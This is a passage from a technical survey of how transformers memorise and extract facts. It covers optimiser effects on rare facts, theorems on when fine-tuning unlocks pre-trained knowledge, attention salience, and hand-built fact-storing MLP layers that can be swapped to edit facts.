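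The exponents measured in the three-step experiments are close to the theorem's predictions. With L proportional to V and N close to its minimum, the number of parameters a model without an MLP needed grew as V^2.02, compared with a predicted V^2. With N proportional to V^1.5, the exponent fell to 1.42, compared with a predicted 1.32. However, the researchers fitted these exponents at accuracies of 10% to 15%, whereas the theorem concerns accuracy close to 100%.

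They then trained the model without an MLP for 16 passes over the data with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. With long prompts and few examples, the model's capacity was close to the three-step prediction after one pass and nearly optimal by the end. Smaller batches also helped. Shorter prompts and more examples increased capacity throughout training, so the direction of the trade-off seems general. However, the large loss of capacity from long prompts occurred mostly early in training, as did the differences between architectures in Part 3.3.

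### What the mark and the frozen weights leave out

Because of the mark, attention has to learn only one direction, the trigger, and every example helps teach it, whichever fact the example contains. In this respect, the task is closer than the linear model to the transformers that learned to attend to names in general.

Vural and colleagues justify the mark by assuming that earlier layers have already flagged the relevant token. The biography experiments give this some support, because the first layer of those models learned to gather the parts of a name at its last token within a few hundred steps, well before the plateau ended. But Zucchet and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their data, where recognising the name also helps to predict which sentence comes next.

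The task has no relations either. All answers are equally common and depend only on the marked token, so the model has no cue like "birth city" on which to base an informed guess. The theorem therefore cannot reproduce the relation-only stage, but it does describe the problem that keeps a model there, which is finding the right token when attention starts in the wrong place.

In the version with an MLP, training changes only the output weights, and the input weights stay at their random starting values. The MLP noise comes directly from those random weights, and training them might reduce it. The proof also requires the MLP's nonlinear function to be a polynomial with particular properties, which rules out ReLU. Vural and colleagues expect longer training to make some of these requirements unnecessary.

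### Optimisers and rare facts

Some real-world facts appear far more often than others, and the training algorithm affects how quickly a model learns the rare ones. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a single matrix with random embeddings and no attention. The frequency of the i-th most common fact is again proportional to i^(−α), here with α above 1.

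At the start of training, the gradient is roughly a sum of outer products, one for each fact, weighted by the fact's frequency. If α is 1.5, the tenth fact has about a thirtieth of the weight of the first. After one step of plain gradient descent, interference from the common facts drowns out the rare ones.

Muon, a newer optimiser, writes the gradient matrix as USVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and S is a diagonal matrix of their strengths, and applies UVᵀ instead. All directions then have the same strength, so the common facts no longer dominate. Kim and colleagues prove that one step of Muon stores about the d^(1 + 1/(2α)) most common facts, while one step of gradient descent stores only about d^(1/(2α)). Muon does as well as Newton's method, which uses second derivatives and needs far more computation. They also analyse a simplified update over several steps, which gives the following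 growth rates for α = 1.5, leaving out logarithmic factors.

| Steps | Facts stored by gradient descent | Facts stored by Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d^0.33 | d^1.33 |
| 2 | d^0.67 | d^1.56 |
| 3 | d | d^1.70 |
| 4 | d^1.33 | d^1.80 |

Both methods approach the limit of about d², so Muon's advantage is greatest early in training. The advantage also depends on large batches. Gradient descent stops benefiting from larger batches at about √d examples, while Muon keeps improving up to about d^(α + 1/2). With small batches, the two store equally many facts, because neither can learn a fact that the batch doesn't contain.

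In the biography experiments, making some people appear more often than others shortened the plateau, but the model was slow to learn about the rare ones. An optimiser that learns rare facts faster should reduce that delay. However, those experiments used a variant of Adam, while the table makes its comparison with plain gradient descent.

In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that Muon learns common and rare facts about equally well in a one-layer memory, while how evenly Adam learns them depends on the embeddings. According to Kim and colleagues, the proof assumes orthogonal embeddings, so it covers at most d facts. Wang and colleagues also trained a 160-million-parameter model on web text, using Muon for some weight matrices and Adam for the rest.

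| Matrices trained with Muon | Loss on held-out text after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 3.924 |
| Query and key | 3.893 |
| Value and output | 3.764 |
| Value, output and MLP | 3.586 |
| All of these | 3.565 |

Using Muon for the value, output and MLP matrices gave 94% of the full improvement. The storage constructions keep facts in these matrices, whereas the query and key matrices only direct attention. But the loss reflects everything that helps predict web text, including grammar and style, so it does not isolate factual recall. In a separate test where some facts appeared far more often than others, both optimisers did well on the common facts, and Muon did better on the rare ones.

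## A proof of when fine-tuning unlocks facts learned in pre-training

In the training theories above, a model is tested on the same kind of prompt it was trained on, so these theories cannot separate memorisation from extraction. Xu and Chen (2025) separate the two in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*. They analyse a simplified transformer that learns facts from sentences in pre-training and then learns a question format by fine-tuning on some of those facts. They prove that its ability to answer questions about the other facts depends on whether the facts used in fine-tuning cover the phrases that expressed the others in pre-training.

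### Five-token sentences and questions without a relation

Every pre-training sentence has five tokens: a context token, an ending token that always follows it, a subject, a relation phrase and an answer. The last three might be "Anya", "was born in" and "Princeton". All the facts concern a single relation, such as birthplace. T interchangeable phrases, called templates, can express this relation, such as "comes from" or "hails from". Each subject has one answer, and no two subjects have the same answer.

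Frequent facts appear with K different templates, drawn at random from the T available, while rare facts appear with only one. Xu and Chen modelled this on the multiplicity of the biographies in Part 3.1. The context token stands for irrelevant text around a fact. It is the same in every sentence, and its embedding has such a large norm that it dominates the others until training shifts attention away from it.

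The model learns three predictions from each sentence: the ending token after the context, the template after the subject, and the answer after the subject and template. A question consists of the subject and a format token that never occurs in pre-training. It contains no template, so the model has to predict "Princeton" from "Anya" and the format token. Fine-tuning uses n of the frequent facts, and the test covers all the remaining facts, both frequent and rare.

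The model has one attention layer and an MLP. A single matrix determines the attention scores, and the layer adds the weighted average of the token embeddings to the embedding of the last token. In the MLP, each possible output token has its own group of m neurons, and the token's score is proportional to their average activation. Training changes the neurons' input weights but not their output weights. All embeddings are orthogonal.

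Xu and Chen checked these simplifications on sentences without context, using 1,000 subjects and five templates. The lowest possible loss was 0.805, because half of the predictions are guesses among five equally likely templates. The simplified model reached 0.820 and a standard one-layer transformer reached 0.806. A model without an MLP did not get below 5.59. Xu and Chen attribute this to its much smaller number of parameters, so it does not contradict the finding in Part 3.3 that models can store biographies in attention alone.

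They also report 99% to 100% accuracy on questions for the models with an MLP, but this is weak evidence of extraction. By their description, they split the data between fine-tuning and testing at random by sentence rather than by subject. Each subject has five sentences that all produce the same question, so about 15 in 16 test questions also appear in fine-tuning.

### What fine-tuning changes

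In the proof, attention learns to ignore the context token within the first two steps of pre-training, which use a high learning rate. It then attends about equally to the subject and the template while the MLP learns the facts. Since both tokens help predict "Princeton", the neurons for "Princeton" learn to respond to "Anya" as well as to "was born in". But the neurons for "was born in" also respond to "Anya", because that template followed her name in pre-training.

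This causes trouble when the model first receives a question. The format token is new and has almost no effect, so the scores depend on "Anya", which activates both her answer and her templates. The model may then continue with "was born in" instead of answering "Princeton".

Fine-tuning solves this by training the model not to produce templates after the format token. In the first step, the weight from the format token to each template's neurons falls by an amount proportional to 1/T, while the weight to each fine-tuned answer rises by an amount proportional to 1/n. If there are many more fine-tuned facts than templates, the template weights change much more than the answer weights. The templates are also suppressed in questions about other people, because every question contains the format token. If the sentences about Carlos and Anya both used "was born in", fine-tuning on Carlos suppresses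 that template in questions about Anya. Her answer, which pre-training had already linked to her name, then has the highest score.

Xu and Chen describe fine-tuning as turning the question format into a trigger for the relation features stored in pre-training, and they say the model relies heavily on the template to find the answer. Their proof differs somewhat from this description. In the proof, the link from name to answer already exists, and fine-tuning removes whatever competes with it.

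If no fine-tuned fact used Anya's template, nothing suppresses that template, and the model replies "was born in" instead of a city. Xu and Chen call this a stylised form of hallucination, but "hallucination" normally refers to a plausible false answer, such as the wrong city.

### How many facts fine-tuning has to cover

Theorem 1 first guarantees that pre-training brings the loss close to the minimum. If n is at least a constant times T, fine-tuning then gives an error rate on the remaining facts of at most

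T · exp(−nK² / (2T²)).

The error falls as the number of fine-tuned facts or the multiplicity grows, and rises with the number of templates in the language. Xu and Chen present the effect of the number of templates as a new prediction, which the complexity of natural language had hidden in earlier experiments.

The theorem also describes when fine-tuning fails. Since n facts with K templates each can cover at most nK templates, many of the T templates must stay uncovered if nK is well below T. The proof shows that if nK/T is at most some constant C below 1, the error rate is at least 1 − C.

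A simple calculation, separate from the theorem, illustrates coverage. If there are 50 templates and fine-tuning uses 20 facts, the chance that none of those facts used a particular template is (1 − K/50)²⁰.

| | K = 1 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 20 facts leave a given template uncovered | 67% | 12% |
| Facts needed for Theorem 1 to guarantee at most 1% error | about 42,600 | about 1,700 |

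In the calculation, using five wordings helps about as much as fine-tuning on five times as many facts. With K = 1, 100 facts would leave a template uncovered 13% of the time. The theorem's bound squares K, so five wordings help as much as 25 times as many facts. The two differ because the proof requires every template to get at least half of its average coverage and uses a loose inequality to guarantee it. The finding that more wordings help is therefore more trustworthy than the squared dependence on K.

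In the failure argument, a fact counts as lost if even one of its templates is uncovered, so a fact with more templates has more ways to fail. In the example with K = 5, a rare fact has an 88% chance of having its only template covered, while a frequent fact has a 52% chance of having all five covered. Multiplicity helps in this theory because the facts used in *fine-tuning* cover more templates, not because a reworded fact is itself easier to extract.

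### Low-rank updates and early stopping

The theorem extends to low-rank fine-tuning in which each step replaces the gradient with its best rank-1 approximation. This works because the main part of the gradient already has rank 1. It is the outer product of the format token's embedding and a list of changes, one for each neuron. The method differs from LoRA in detail, but the result suggests why a small correction can be enough to teach a question format.

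The proof requires far more data for low-rank fine-tuning, with n at least a constant times mT². Xu and Chen think this is an artefact of the proof, and their experiment supports them. It used 30 templates, so mT² would be 90,000 if it also used 100 neurons per output, as their main synthetic experiments did. Full and low-rank fine-tuning both gave 38% accuracy with 10 facts, 61% with 15, 91% with 20 and 100% with 40.

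Fine-tuning for too long can undo the benefit. Each step also strengthens the link from the format token to the fine-tuned answers, and eventually this link can outweigh the one from the subject. The model may then give Carlos's birthplace when asked about Anya, which is closer to what people usually mean by hallucination. The guarantee therefore covers only a limited number of steps. In the synthetic experiments, Xu and Chen ran 2,000 steps of fine-tuning and chose the step count with the best accuracy on unseen facts. Their results therefore show the accuracy achievable when fine-tuning stops at the ideal point.

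### Experiments with GPT-2, Llama and PopQA

Xu and Chen tested the predicted trends on the five-token data, using both their simplified model and a standard 12-layer GPT-2 without positional encoding. In both models, accuracy on unseen facts, averaged over five random seeds, rose with the multiplicity and the number of fine-tuned facts, and fell as the number of templates grew. During pre-training, they multiplied the gradients from rare facts by K so that the frequent facts did not dominate.

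For more natural text, they used PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on sentences about films and their directors, such as "The Good Earth was shaped by Sidney Franklin", with several phrasings per film. After fine-tuning on questions about some of the films, exact-match accuracy on the others again rose with multiplicity and with the amount of fine-tuning data.

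They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, an existing model with about a billion parameters, on PopQA questions about capitals. Fine-tuning on places with many Wikipedia page views gave 26.36% exact-match accuracy, compared with 20.93% for places with few. The F1 scores, which give partial credit, were 28.68 and 22.74.

The GPT-2 experiments test the theory more directly than the Llama experiment, because Xu and Chen controlled how many phrasings each fact had. The Llama experiment uses page views as a proxy for multiplicity, and well-known places differ from obscure ones in other ways too. None of the experiments tests what happens when other text comes between the subject and the fact. Each film sentence, like each five-token sentence, contains only a subject, a phrase and an answer, so the model has no other text to predict the answer from.

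### Why the theory does not explain the single biographies

Xu and Chen present their result as an explanation of why knowledge augmentation helps in Part 3.1. That explanation holds only if the models trained on one biography per person failed for lack of coverage. But Allen-Zhu and Li used only 46 to 52 templates per attribute and fine-tuned on 50,000 people. Even with one biography each, any given template would have appeared in the biographies of about 1,000 of those people.

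With T = 50, K = 1 and n = 50,000, the theorem's bound on the error rate is about 0.2%, but the actual error rate was over 90%. Coverage also cannot explain why five wordings in a fixed order helped, since a single wording already covered every template many times.

The bound does not strictly apply to the biographies, because the theorem also assumes a very large embedding dimension. Orthogonal embeddings alone would require more than 100,000 dimensions for 100,000 single-token subjects, compared with 768 in the biography model. The proof requires the dimension to grow even faster. But the smaller dimension does not explain the biography model's failure, since the same architecture succeeded with five shuffled wordings.

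The theory cannot represent the shortcut from Anya's birthday and university to her employer. In the five-token sentences, the context is the same for everyone and many people share each template, so only the subject can identify the answer. Pre-training therefore always links the answer to the name. Xu and Chen note that their analysis extends to several randomly assigned contexts, but a context shared by many people still cannot identify one person. The theory would need context tokens specific to each person, such as a birth date, and a proof of when training links the answer to those tokens instead of to the subject.

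Treating all the wording between the name and the employer as one long template does not rescue the coverage explanation. The sentences up to and including the employer's have about 270 million combinations of templates, far too many for 50,000 people to cover. That would explain the failure with single biographies, but it would also predict failure with five shuffled wordings, since shuffling creates still more combinations.

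Birth dates give a fairer test, because in the basic data they follow only the name and a template, as in Xu and Chen's sentences. With 46 templates, the bound predicts an error rate below 0.1%, but the model got 67% of the birth dates wrong. Something besides the preceding attributes must have made extraction difficult. Possible causes include names and dates that span several tokens and the need to distinguish six kinds of question, but the theory includes neither.

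The theory seems to fit the result of the celebrity experiment better, but it explains the result differently. Xu and Chen prove that fine-tuning on frequent facts can unlock rare ones, just as fine-tuning on questions about celebrities unlocked facts about people with only one biography. Allen-Zhu and Li found a negligible difference when they fine-tuned on half of the people with one biography instead of the celebrities. The facts were extractable because the celebrities were in the *pre-training* data, whoever the fine-tuning questions were about. In Xu and Chen's theory, the facts are always extractable after pre-training, and success depends only on whether fine-tuning covers their templates.

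### When fine-tuning on little-known facts does harm

How well a model already knows the facts used in fine-tuning can also matter. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that fine-tuning a model on facts it knows poorly makes it worse at recalling others, even when the fine-tuning answers are true and the facts all occurred in pre-training. They form each question by putting a new prompt token after the subject, much as Xu and Chen later did, but they use a different token for each relation.

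Their theory concerns a one-layer transformer with attention but no MLP. It defines the *salience* of a fact as the score that the subject alone gives to the right answer:

salience = a · (W_V s),

where s and a are the embeddings of the subject and the answer, and W_V is the value matrix, which stores the facts. The new prompt token carries no knowledge from pre-training, so the model can answer only from what it has linked to the subject.

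Even if W_V holds every fact, the model can give wrong answers when it pays too little attention to the subject. The attention a fact needs is inversely proportional to its salience, so less salient facts are lost first. Ghosal and colleagues call this attention imbalance. They prove that each fine-tuning example shifts attention towards whichever token does more to correct the current prediction. To decide which it is, one compares

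(a − f) · (W_V s) and (a − f) · (W_V p),

where p is the embedding of the prompt token and f is the model's current distribution over possible answers. If the first quantity is larger, the step raises attention to the subject, and if it is smaller, the step lowers it. The change affects every subject in questions with the same prompt token.

Suppose a fine-tuning example asks what sport Patrick Edema plays. Edema is an obscure footballer, so the model associates his name only weakly with the answer, while "soccer" is a good guess for any question about sport. Training on many such examples teaches the model to rely on the question and ignore the name. This resembles the early stage of pre-training, when a model uses only the relation. Examples about well-known footballers instead teach the model to use the name, because it already associates the name strongly with the answer.

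Ghosal and colleagues also prove that salience grows at least in proportion to the number of times a fact appears in pre-training, provided the subject does not appear too often with other relations. In their simulations, fine-tuning on the most popular facts gave about 10% better accuracy than fine-tuning on the least popular. The gap shrank with longer pre-training and was larger when popularity was more uneven.

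They tested the prediction on Llama-7B with PopQA questions about countries, sports and occupations. To rule out differences in the answers, both fine-tuning sets contained only questions whose answers were "USA", "soccer" or "actor", and the test contained only questions with other answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on questions with other answers |
|---|---|
| None | 20.1% |
| Less popular subjects | 37.4% |
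| More popular subjects | 44.5% |

Fine-tuning on obscure facts was still much better than no fine-tuning. The two fine-tuned models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, but the model fine-tuned on popular facts did increasingly better than the other as the test included less popular ones. This makes it unlikely that popular training data helped merely by resembling the test data. The model fine-tuned on popular facts also attended more to the subject's name, as the theory predicts.

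The same pattern appeared on history questions from MMLU, where the researchers used the model's loss to judge how well it knew each fact. Llama-7B scored 61.4% when fine-tuned on the better-known half, 55.6% on the other half, and 58.8% on all the data. On the other benchmarks, a random half of the data did almost as well as the most popular half, which suggests that developers don't need to remove every obscure fact. Including some well-known facts may be enough to keep attention on the names.

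In Xu and Chen's result on capitals, popular places may have helped either because pre-training described them in more ways, so that they covered more templates, or because their names had stronger links to the answers. An experiment would have to vary multiplicity and exposure separately to tell these explanations apart.

Salience also describes the single biographies better than coverage does. If a model predicts Anya's employer from her birthday and university, her name alone gives little support to the right answer, so the fact has low salience even though the model has memorised it. Fine-tuning on such facts would then teach the model to ignore names and guess. But Ghosal and colleagues don't prove this. Their guarantee ties salience to the number of exposures, and each person in the basic biographies had 540. The sentences in their analysis contain only a subject, a relation and an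 answer, so they too leave out the text that makes the shortcut possible.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) studies fine-tuning on facts a model does not know at all. It interprets the resulting errors as forgetting and measures them by accuracy on held-out facts the model knew well before fine-tuning. In Ghosal and colleagues' theory, the value matrix keeps the facts and only attention changes. A fall in accuracy is consistent with both accounts, so to distinguish them we would have to test whether the facts the model now gets wrong can still be recovered from its weights.

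### Fine-tuning a model to infer the relation

In both theories, the kind of fact to give is clear from the question format, if only because there is just one kind. Other researchers have studied prompts in which the model must infer this from examples. Given "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," it should continue with "Greece", even without an instruction to name the country.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on 256 subjects with eight attributes each. In pre-training, filler tokens separated the subject from each attribute, and their statistical pattern indicated which kind of attribute would follow. The model learned the facts but scored close to zero on prompts made up of examples without filler. After fine-tuning on such prompts for half of the subjects, it could also answer them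 for the other half. Fine-tuning on prompts with one to five filler tokens also worked, even though the test prompts had none.

This is closer to Part 3.1 than the five-token sentences are, because each training text gives several attributes of the same subject. But the attributes appear in random order and every training step uses newly generated text, so it corresponds to the reworded and shuffled biographies and does not test what happens with a single fixed text.

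In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) prove that attention can learn this kind of task. They give a one-layer transformer a ready-made MLP that stores every fact as a triple and returns the third part when given any two. Fine-tuning leaves the MLP unchanged. Each prompt contains two subjects with their answers and a third subject without one. The model must output the relation and then the third subject's answer.

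Suppose the examples are "Jack, Boston" and "Alice, New York", which are their birthplaces. If Jack works in New York and Alice in Boston, the prompt contains the right tokens for both relations, and the model has to determine which tokens belong together. Let v₁ to v₄ be the attention weights on Jack, Boston, Alice and New York. The MLP squares its neurons' inputs, so, apart from terms common to both, it gives the two relations these scores:

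birthplace: (v₁ + v₂)² + (v₃ + v₄)²

workplace: (v₁ + v₄)² + (v₂ + v₃)²

The birthplace score minus the workplace score is 2(v₁ − v₃)(v₂ − v₄). With equal weights of 0.25, both scores are 0.5, so they don't favor either answer. With weights of 0.4 on each token of the first pair and 0.1 on each token of the second, birthplace scores 0.68 and workplace still scores 0.5. The model therefore has to attend equally to the two tokens within an example but more to one example than to the other.

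Training produces this pattern in two stages. The model first learns to ignore the third subject when identifying the relation, which leaves it near the point where the examples have equal weight. A small random change to the model's parameters then makes these weights unequal, and further training widens the difference. Once the model has produced the relation, it only needs to attend to the third subject to get the answer from the MLP.

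Under some assumptions about the relations, the model reaches at least 99% accuracy after fine-tuning on a number of examples that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of subjects. In experiments on identifying the relation, eight prompts were often enough. So few examples can be enough because the analysis trains only 13 attention weights, which depend on a token's position, not its identity. Fine-tuning must also include the relation as an intermediate target. The researchers prove that accuracy cannot exceed one third without it.

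Eight prompts are far fewer than the 300,000 question-answer pairs that failed to unlock the single biographies. The MLP accounts for much of the difference, because it already returns the right answer for any subject and relation, so fine-tuning only has to supply the right inputs. The researchers found a similar attention pattern when they pre-trained the MLP themselves, but they used pairs of tokens drawn at random from each triple. These inputs had no surrounding text for the model to rely on, and the model was trained to recall subjects from answers as often as answers from subjects.

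## Fact-storing layers built by hand and placed in a transformer

The proof about prompts with examples assumes that the transformer already has an MLP that stores every fact. A group of researchers, mostly at Stanford University, has found ways to calculate the weights of such an MLP without gradient descent, and has put the resulting MLPs into working transformers. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues split the MLP into an encoder and a decoder in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025). Garcia, Liu and colleagues use a simpler design that adds up input-output products in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026).

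Both papers try to go beyond the MLP memory theorem of Nichani and colleagues, which assumes embeddings spread evenly in all directions. In real language models, the vectors that reach an MLP cluster in some directions. The theorem also guarantees much less storage than an MLP can achieve. Dugan and colleagues read it as needing at least F(log F)¹² parameters to store F facts, while the information-theoretic minimum grows as F log F. For 1,000 facts, the extra factor of (log F)¹¹ is over a billion, although the gap they measured is far smaller. Finally, the theorem requires only that the right answer score highest by any margin, which is often not enough inside a transformer.

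### Fact sets, storage cost and margin

A fact set is a table that assigns one value to each key, such as Paris to France. There is no separate relation, so a key for Anya's birth city would have to combine her name with "birth city". Let k_i be the embedding of key i, v_j the embedding of value j, and f(i) the value that belongs to key i. When the MLP g receives k_i, the score of value j is g(k_i)·v_j. The margin of fact i over a wrong value j is

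γ_ij = g(k_i)·v_f(i) − g(k_i)·v_j.

The MLP stores the fact set if every margin is positive. Its minimum margin is the smallest over all facts and wrong values.

The storage cost of a type of MLP is the fewest parameters with which it can store *every* possible fact set on the given embeddings. The researchers estimate it experimentally by searching for the narrowest MLP that gets every fact right in random one-to-one tables.

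### An encoder and a decoder

Dugan and colleagues' construction first finds, for each value, the output vector that best separates that value from all the others. This vector is not always the value's own embedding. Suppose the layer should select a value with the embedding (1, 0), and another value has the embedding (2, 0). The output (1, 0) would select the other value, because it scores 1 with the first and 2 with the second. The output (−1, 0) selects the first value, with scores of −1 and −2.

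The construction then multiplies each u by a random matrix to get a short code. Random projections roughly preserve dot products, so the code can be much shorter than the embedding. Its length has to grow only as the logarithm of the number of values, divided by ρ². Here ρ is the decodability of the values, the best worst-case margin that any choice of output vectors can achieve after normalising for length:

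ρ = max over all u of min over i ≠ j of (v_i − v_j)·u_i / (‖u_i‖ ‖v_i − v_j‖).

The next part is the encoder, a gated MLP that maps each key exactly to the code of its value. A gated MLP multiplies its input by two matrices. If one is random and fixed, the output depends linearly on the other, whose weights can then be found by solving linear equations.

For example, let every key contain 1, −1 and 0 in some order, and let the gate set negative entries to zero. The key (1, 0, −1) then activates only the first neuron. If that neuron's other weights are (0, −5, −7), it outputs 7 for this key and 5 for the key (1, −1, 0). The position of the 1 selects a neuron, and the position of the −1 selects one of the numbers stored in it.

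The decoder multiplies the code by the random matrix again, which gives an output close enough to u for the right value to score highest. The whole MLP needs a number of parameters proportional to F log F / ρ². This number grows at the minimum rate if ρ does not shrink as facts are added.

Decodability also predicted how large an MLP had to be to store a fixed number of facts, with an R² above 0.97 for both built and trained MLPs. The largest cosine similarity between any two values, a more familiar measure of crowding, predicted this less well, with an R² of 0.44 for built MLPs and 0.10 for trained ones.

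When the values' embeddings cluster, whitening can help. It shifts and rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, and the MLP's last matrix then undoes the change. Whitening reduced the storage the built MLPs needed by a factor of up to 32. This is close to a best case, because the researchers made the clustered embeddings by stretching evenly spread ones, and whitening exactly reverses such a stretch.

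### A sum of input-output products

A Hebbian memory is a sum of outer products, like the linear memories described earlier. The name comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together. Garcia and colleagues build the same kind of sum from the hidden neurons of a gated MLP,

g(x) = Bφ(x), with φ(x) = (Ax)⊙(Gx),

where A and G are random matrices and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The matrix B is the sum of v_f(i)φ(k_i)ᵀ over all facts. Averaged over the random weights, φ(k)·φ(x) equals (k·x)², so the output is approximately

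g(x) ≈ Σ_i v_f(i) (k_i·x)².

The higher power shrinks chance overlaps between keys, as in Nichani and colleagues' MLP. With m neurons, the approximation adds an error of about 1/√m, or 0.03 for 1,000 neurons.

The margin is then a signal from the right fact plus cross-talk from all the others. For evenly spread embeddings of length d, Garcia and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

minimum margin ≥ 1 − C√(F log F / (md)),

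where C is a constant. The margin is positive once md, and with it the number of parameters, exceeds a constant times F log F. For other embeddings, the cross-talk is multiplied by penalties for crowded keys, crowded values and any tendency for the two to coincide. The parameter count grows with the square of these penalties, so if together they double the cross-talk, the MLP needs four times as many parameters. Nothing in the theorem stops the penalties from growing with the number of facts.

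Garcia and colleagues call this rate information-theoretically optimal, but they measure it in parameters rather than bits. For weights of limited precision, their proof uses a number of bits per parameter that grows as log d, so the total number of bits is somewhat above the minimum.

They also whiten, but rescale the hidden features instead of the embeddings. If a few directions in φ are large for almost every key, those keys overlap there and cross-talk rises. Multiplying B by the inverse of Σ, the average of φ(k_i)φ(k_i)ᵀ over the stored keys, evens out the directions. Another variant replaces the random A and G with least-squares solutions fitted to the facts. It gave the best results, but the capacity proof covers only the plain version.

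The paper's title refers to a theorem that every MLP of this form is a whitened Hebbian memory. Each output of the MLP is Bφ, so averaging the outer products of its outputs and hidden features over a set of inputs gives BΣ, and multiplying by the inverse of Σ recovers B. This works for any inputs for which Σ has an inverse, even if the MLP is untrained and has random weights. The theorem is therefore a useful way to rewrite an MLP, but it is not evidence about how training stores facts.

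### Noisy queries

In a transformer, the MLP rarely receives an exact key, because attention averages over the tokens in the prompt and mixes in some irrelevant ones. Suppose Anya's key is (1, 0) and an irrelevant token has the embedding (0, 1). If attention puts 90% of its weight on Anya and 10% on the irrelevant token, the MLP receives (0.9, 0.1). Two simple layers that both store her birth city can respond differently to the same input (x, y).

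| | Score of Princeton | Score of Chicago | Clean query (1, 0) | Noisy query (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margin | x | 0.9x + 2y | 1 against 0.9, correct | 0.9 against 1.01, wrong |
| Large margin | x | 0.2x + 2y | 1 against 0.2, correct | 0.9 against 0.38, correct |

Sensitivity to the input also matters. If the junk added 0.5y instead of 2y to Chicago's score, the first layer would also still give the right answer, by 0.9 to 0.86.

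Garcia and colleagues saw the effect in an experiment with 2,048 facts. Each prompt contained one key among junk tokens, and the model had to output the key's value. They trained the attention layer separately, froze it, and inserted trained MLPs of increasing width. On clean keys, an MLP was fully accurate as soon as its minimum margin became positive, but the whole transformer reached full accuracy only when the margin was clearly above zero.

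They also prove that a layer tolerates noise up to a constant times

(γ/L) √(d / (F log F)),

where γ is the minimum margin and L, a Lipschitz constant, measures how strongly the layer reacts to changes in its input. The limit falls as the number of facts rises. For a layer filled to capacity, md is about F log F, so the tolerated noise is proportional to 1/√m, and a layer four times as wide tolerates half as much if γ and L stay the same. Meanwhile, the noise from attention increased with the number of junk tokens. The theorem that a transformer block can store facts at the optimal rate assumes that this noise stays below the limit. For ever larger fact sets, that requires either more precise attention or much longer embeddings.

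### Built and trained layers compared

The researchers compared their layers with MLPs trained by gradient descent and with their own implementation of Nichani and colleagues' construction.

| Test | Parameters of the built layer, relative to a trained one | Parameters of Nichani and colleagues' layer, relative to the built one |
|---|---|---|
| Dugan and colleagues, MLP alone | about 20 times | 5 to 150 times |
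| Garcia and colleagues, MLP alone | 6 to 10 times | 10 to 104 times |
| Garcia and colleagues, in a transformer block | at most 3 times | 15 to 63 times |

The 2026 figures are for the fitted variant. The two papers used different trained MLPs as baselines, so the drop from 20 to between 6 and 10 does not measure the improvement exactly.

Dugan and colleagues tested the MLPs inside a transformer by inserting a frozen MLP and training the attention around it. A transformer can pass such a test without using the MLP, by memorising the facts in its attention weights. To rule this out, they measured *fact-adaptive accuracy* by replacing the MLP after training with one that stored different facts, then testing the model on those facts without further training. Both built and trained MLPs could reach over 99% on this measure, with sizes that grew at close to the optimal rate.

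This required considerable changes to the transformer. It had one layer, shared its embeddings with the MLP, and had no residual connections, which normally add each part's input to its output. The researchers also fixed attention's value and output matrices so that attention could only average embeddings, not transform them.

Dugan and colleagues found that the MLPs that store the most facts can be the hardest for a transformer to use. More whitening let an MLP store a larger share of the facts, but the transformer could then retrieve a smaller share of the stored facts. MLPs with a higher Lipschitz constant were also less usable. Dugan and colleagues suspect that such layers make the surrounding transformer harder to train. The later analysis of noise suggests another reason, that a sensitive layer amplifies attention's errors. Neither paper tests the two explanations against each other.

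### When attention stores facts too

Garcia and colleagues repeated the capacity test without swapping the MLP, and required only 99% accuracy on the facts used in training. Transformers with trained MLPs or any version of Garcia and colleagues' construction then stored about 2 to 8 times as many facts per parameter as in the earlier test. The gains were largest for the weakest MLPs, including Nichani and colleagues', whose capacity no longer fell behind as the fact set grew.

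Attention probably stored what the MLP could not. Part of the gain may come from the lower pass mark, since the original test required 100%. Still, the result is consistent with Nichani and colleagues' finding that trained models can trade attention parameters for MLP parameters, and with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models without MLPs can store biographies. A whole transformer's capacity ratio is therefore a poor measure of how efficiently its MLPs store facts.

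### Replacing facts by replacing the layer

If all the facts are in one MLP, replacing that MLP should change the facts the model outputs. Garcia and colleagues tested this with 16,384 pairs of books and authors in sentences such as "The author of 1984 is George Orwell". Each title and each author was a single token. Their one-layer transformer combined a frozen fact-storing MLP with a small trainable component for the wording of the sentences.

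They then assigned new authors to some of the books, trained a new MLP on the complete revised list and swapped it in. They compared this with three existing methods that edit facts by adjusting weights. The score below is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the changed facts, on rewordings of them and on the facts that should have stayed the same.

| Method | 2% of facts changed | 5% changed | 10% changed |
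|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the MLP | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.924 | 0.794 | 0.550 |
| MEMIT | 0.729 | 0.179 | 0.005 |
| ROME | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

Swapping hardly affected the model's predictions of the other words. These MLPs were trained with gradient descent, but one built by formula with twice as many neurons also scored above 0.98. The best rival method reached 0.847 at 10% against that layer.

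The comparison gives swapping an advantage, because the new MLP relearns every fact, including those that should not change, and the researchers designed the transformer to have a replaceable MLP. By contrast, nobody has a complete list of the facts in a commercial language model, and those facts are spread over many layers.

An MLP trained with the usual cross-entropy loss identified every author correctly on its own, but a transformer using it reached only about 90% accuracy. The researchers therefore trained the MLPs to reproduce the authors' embeddings as closely as possible, not just to rank the right author highest.

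### What the built layers leave open about training

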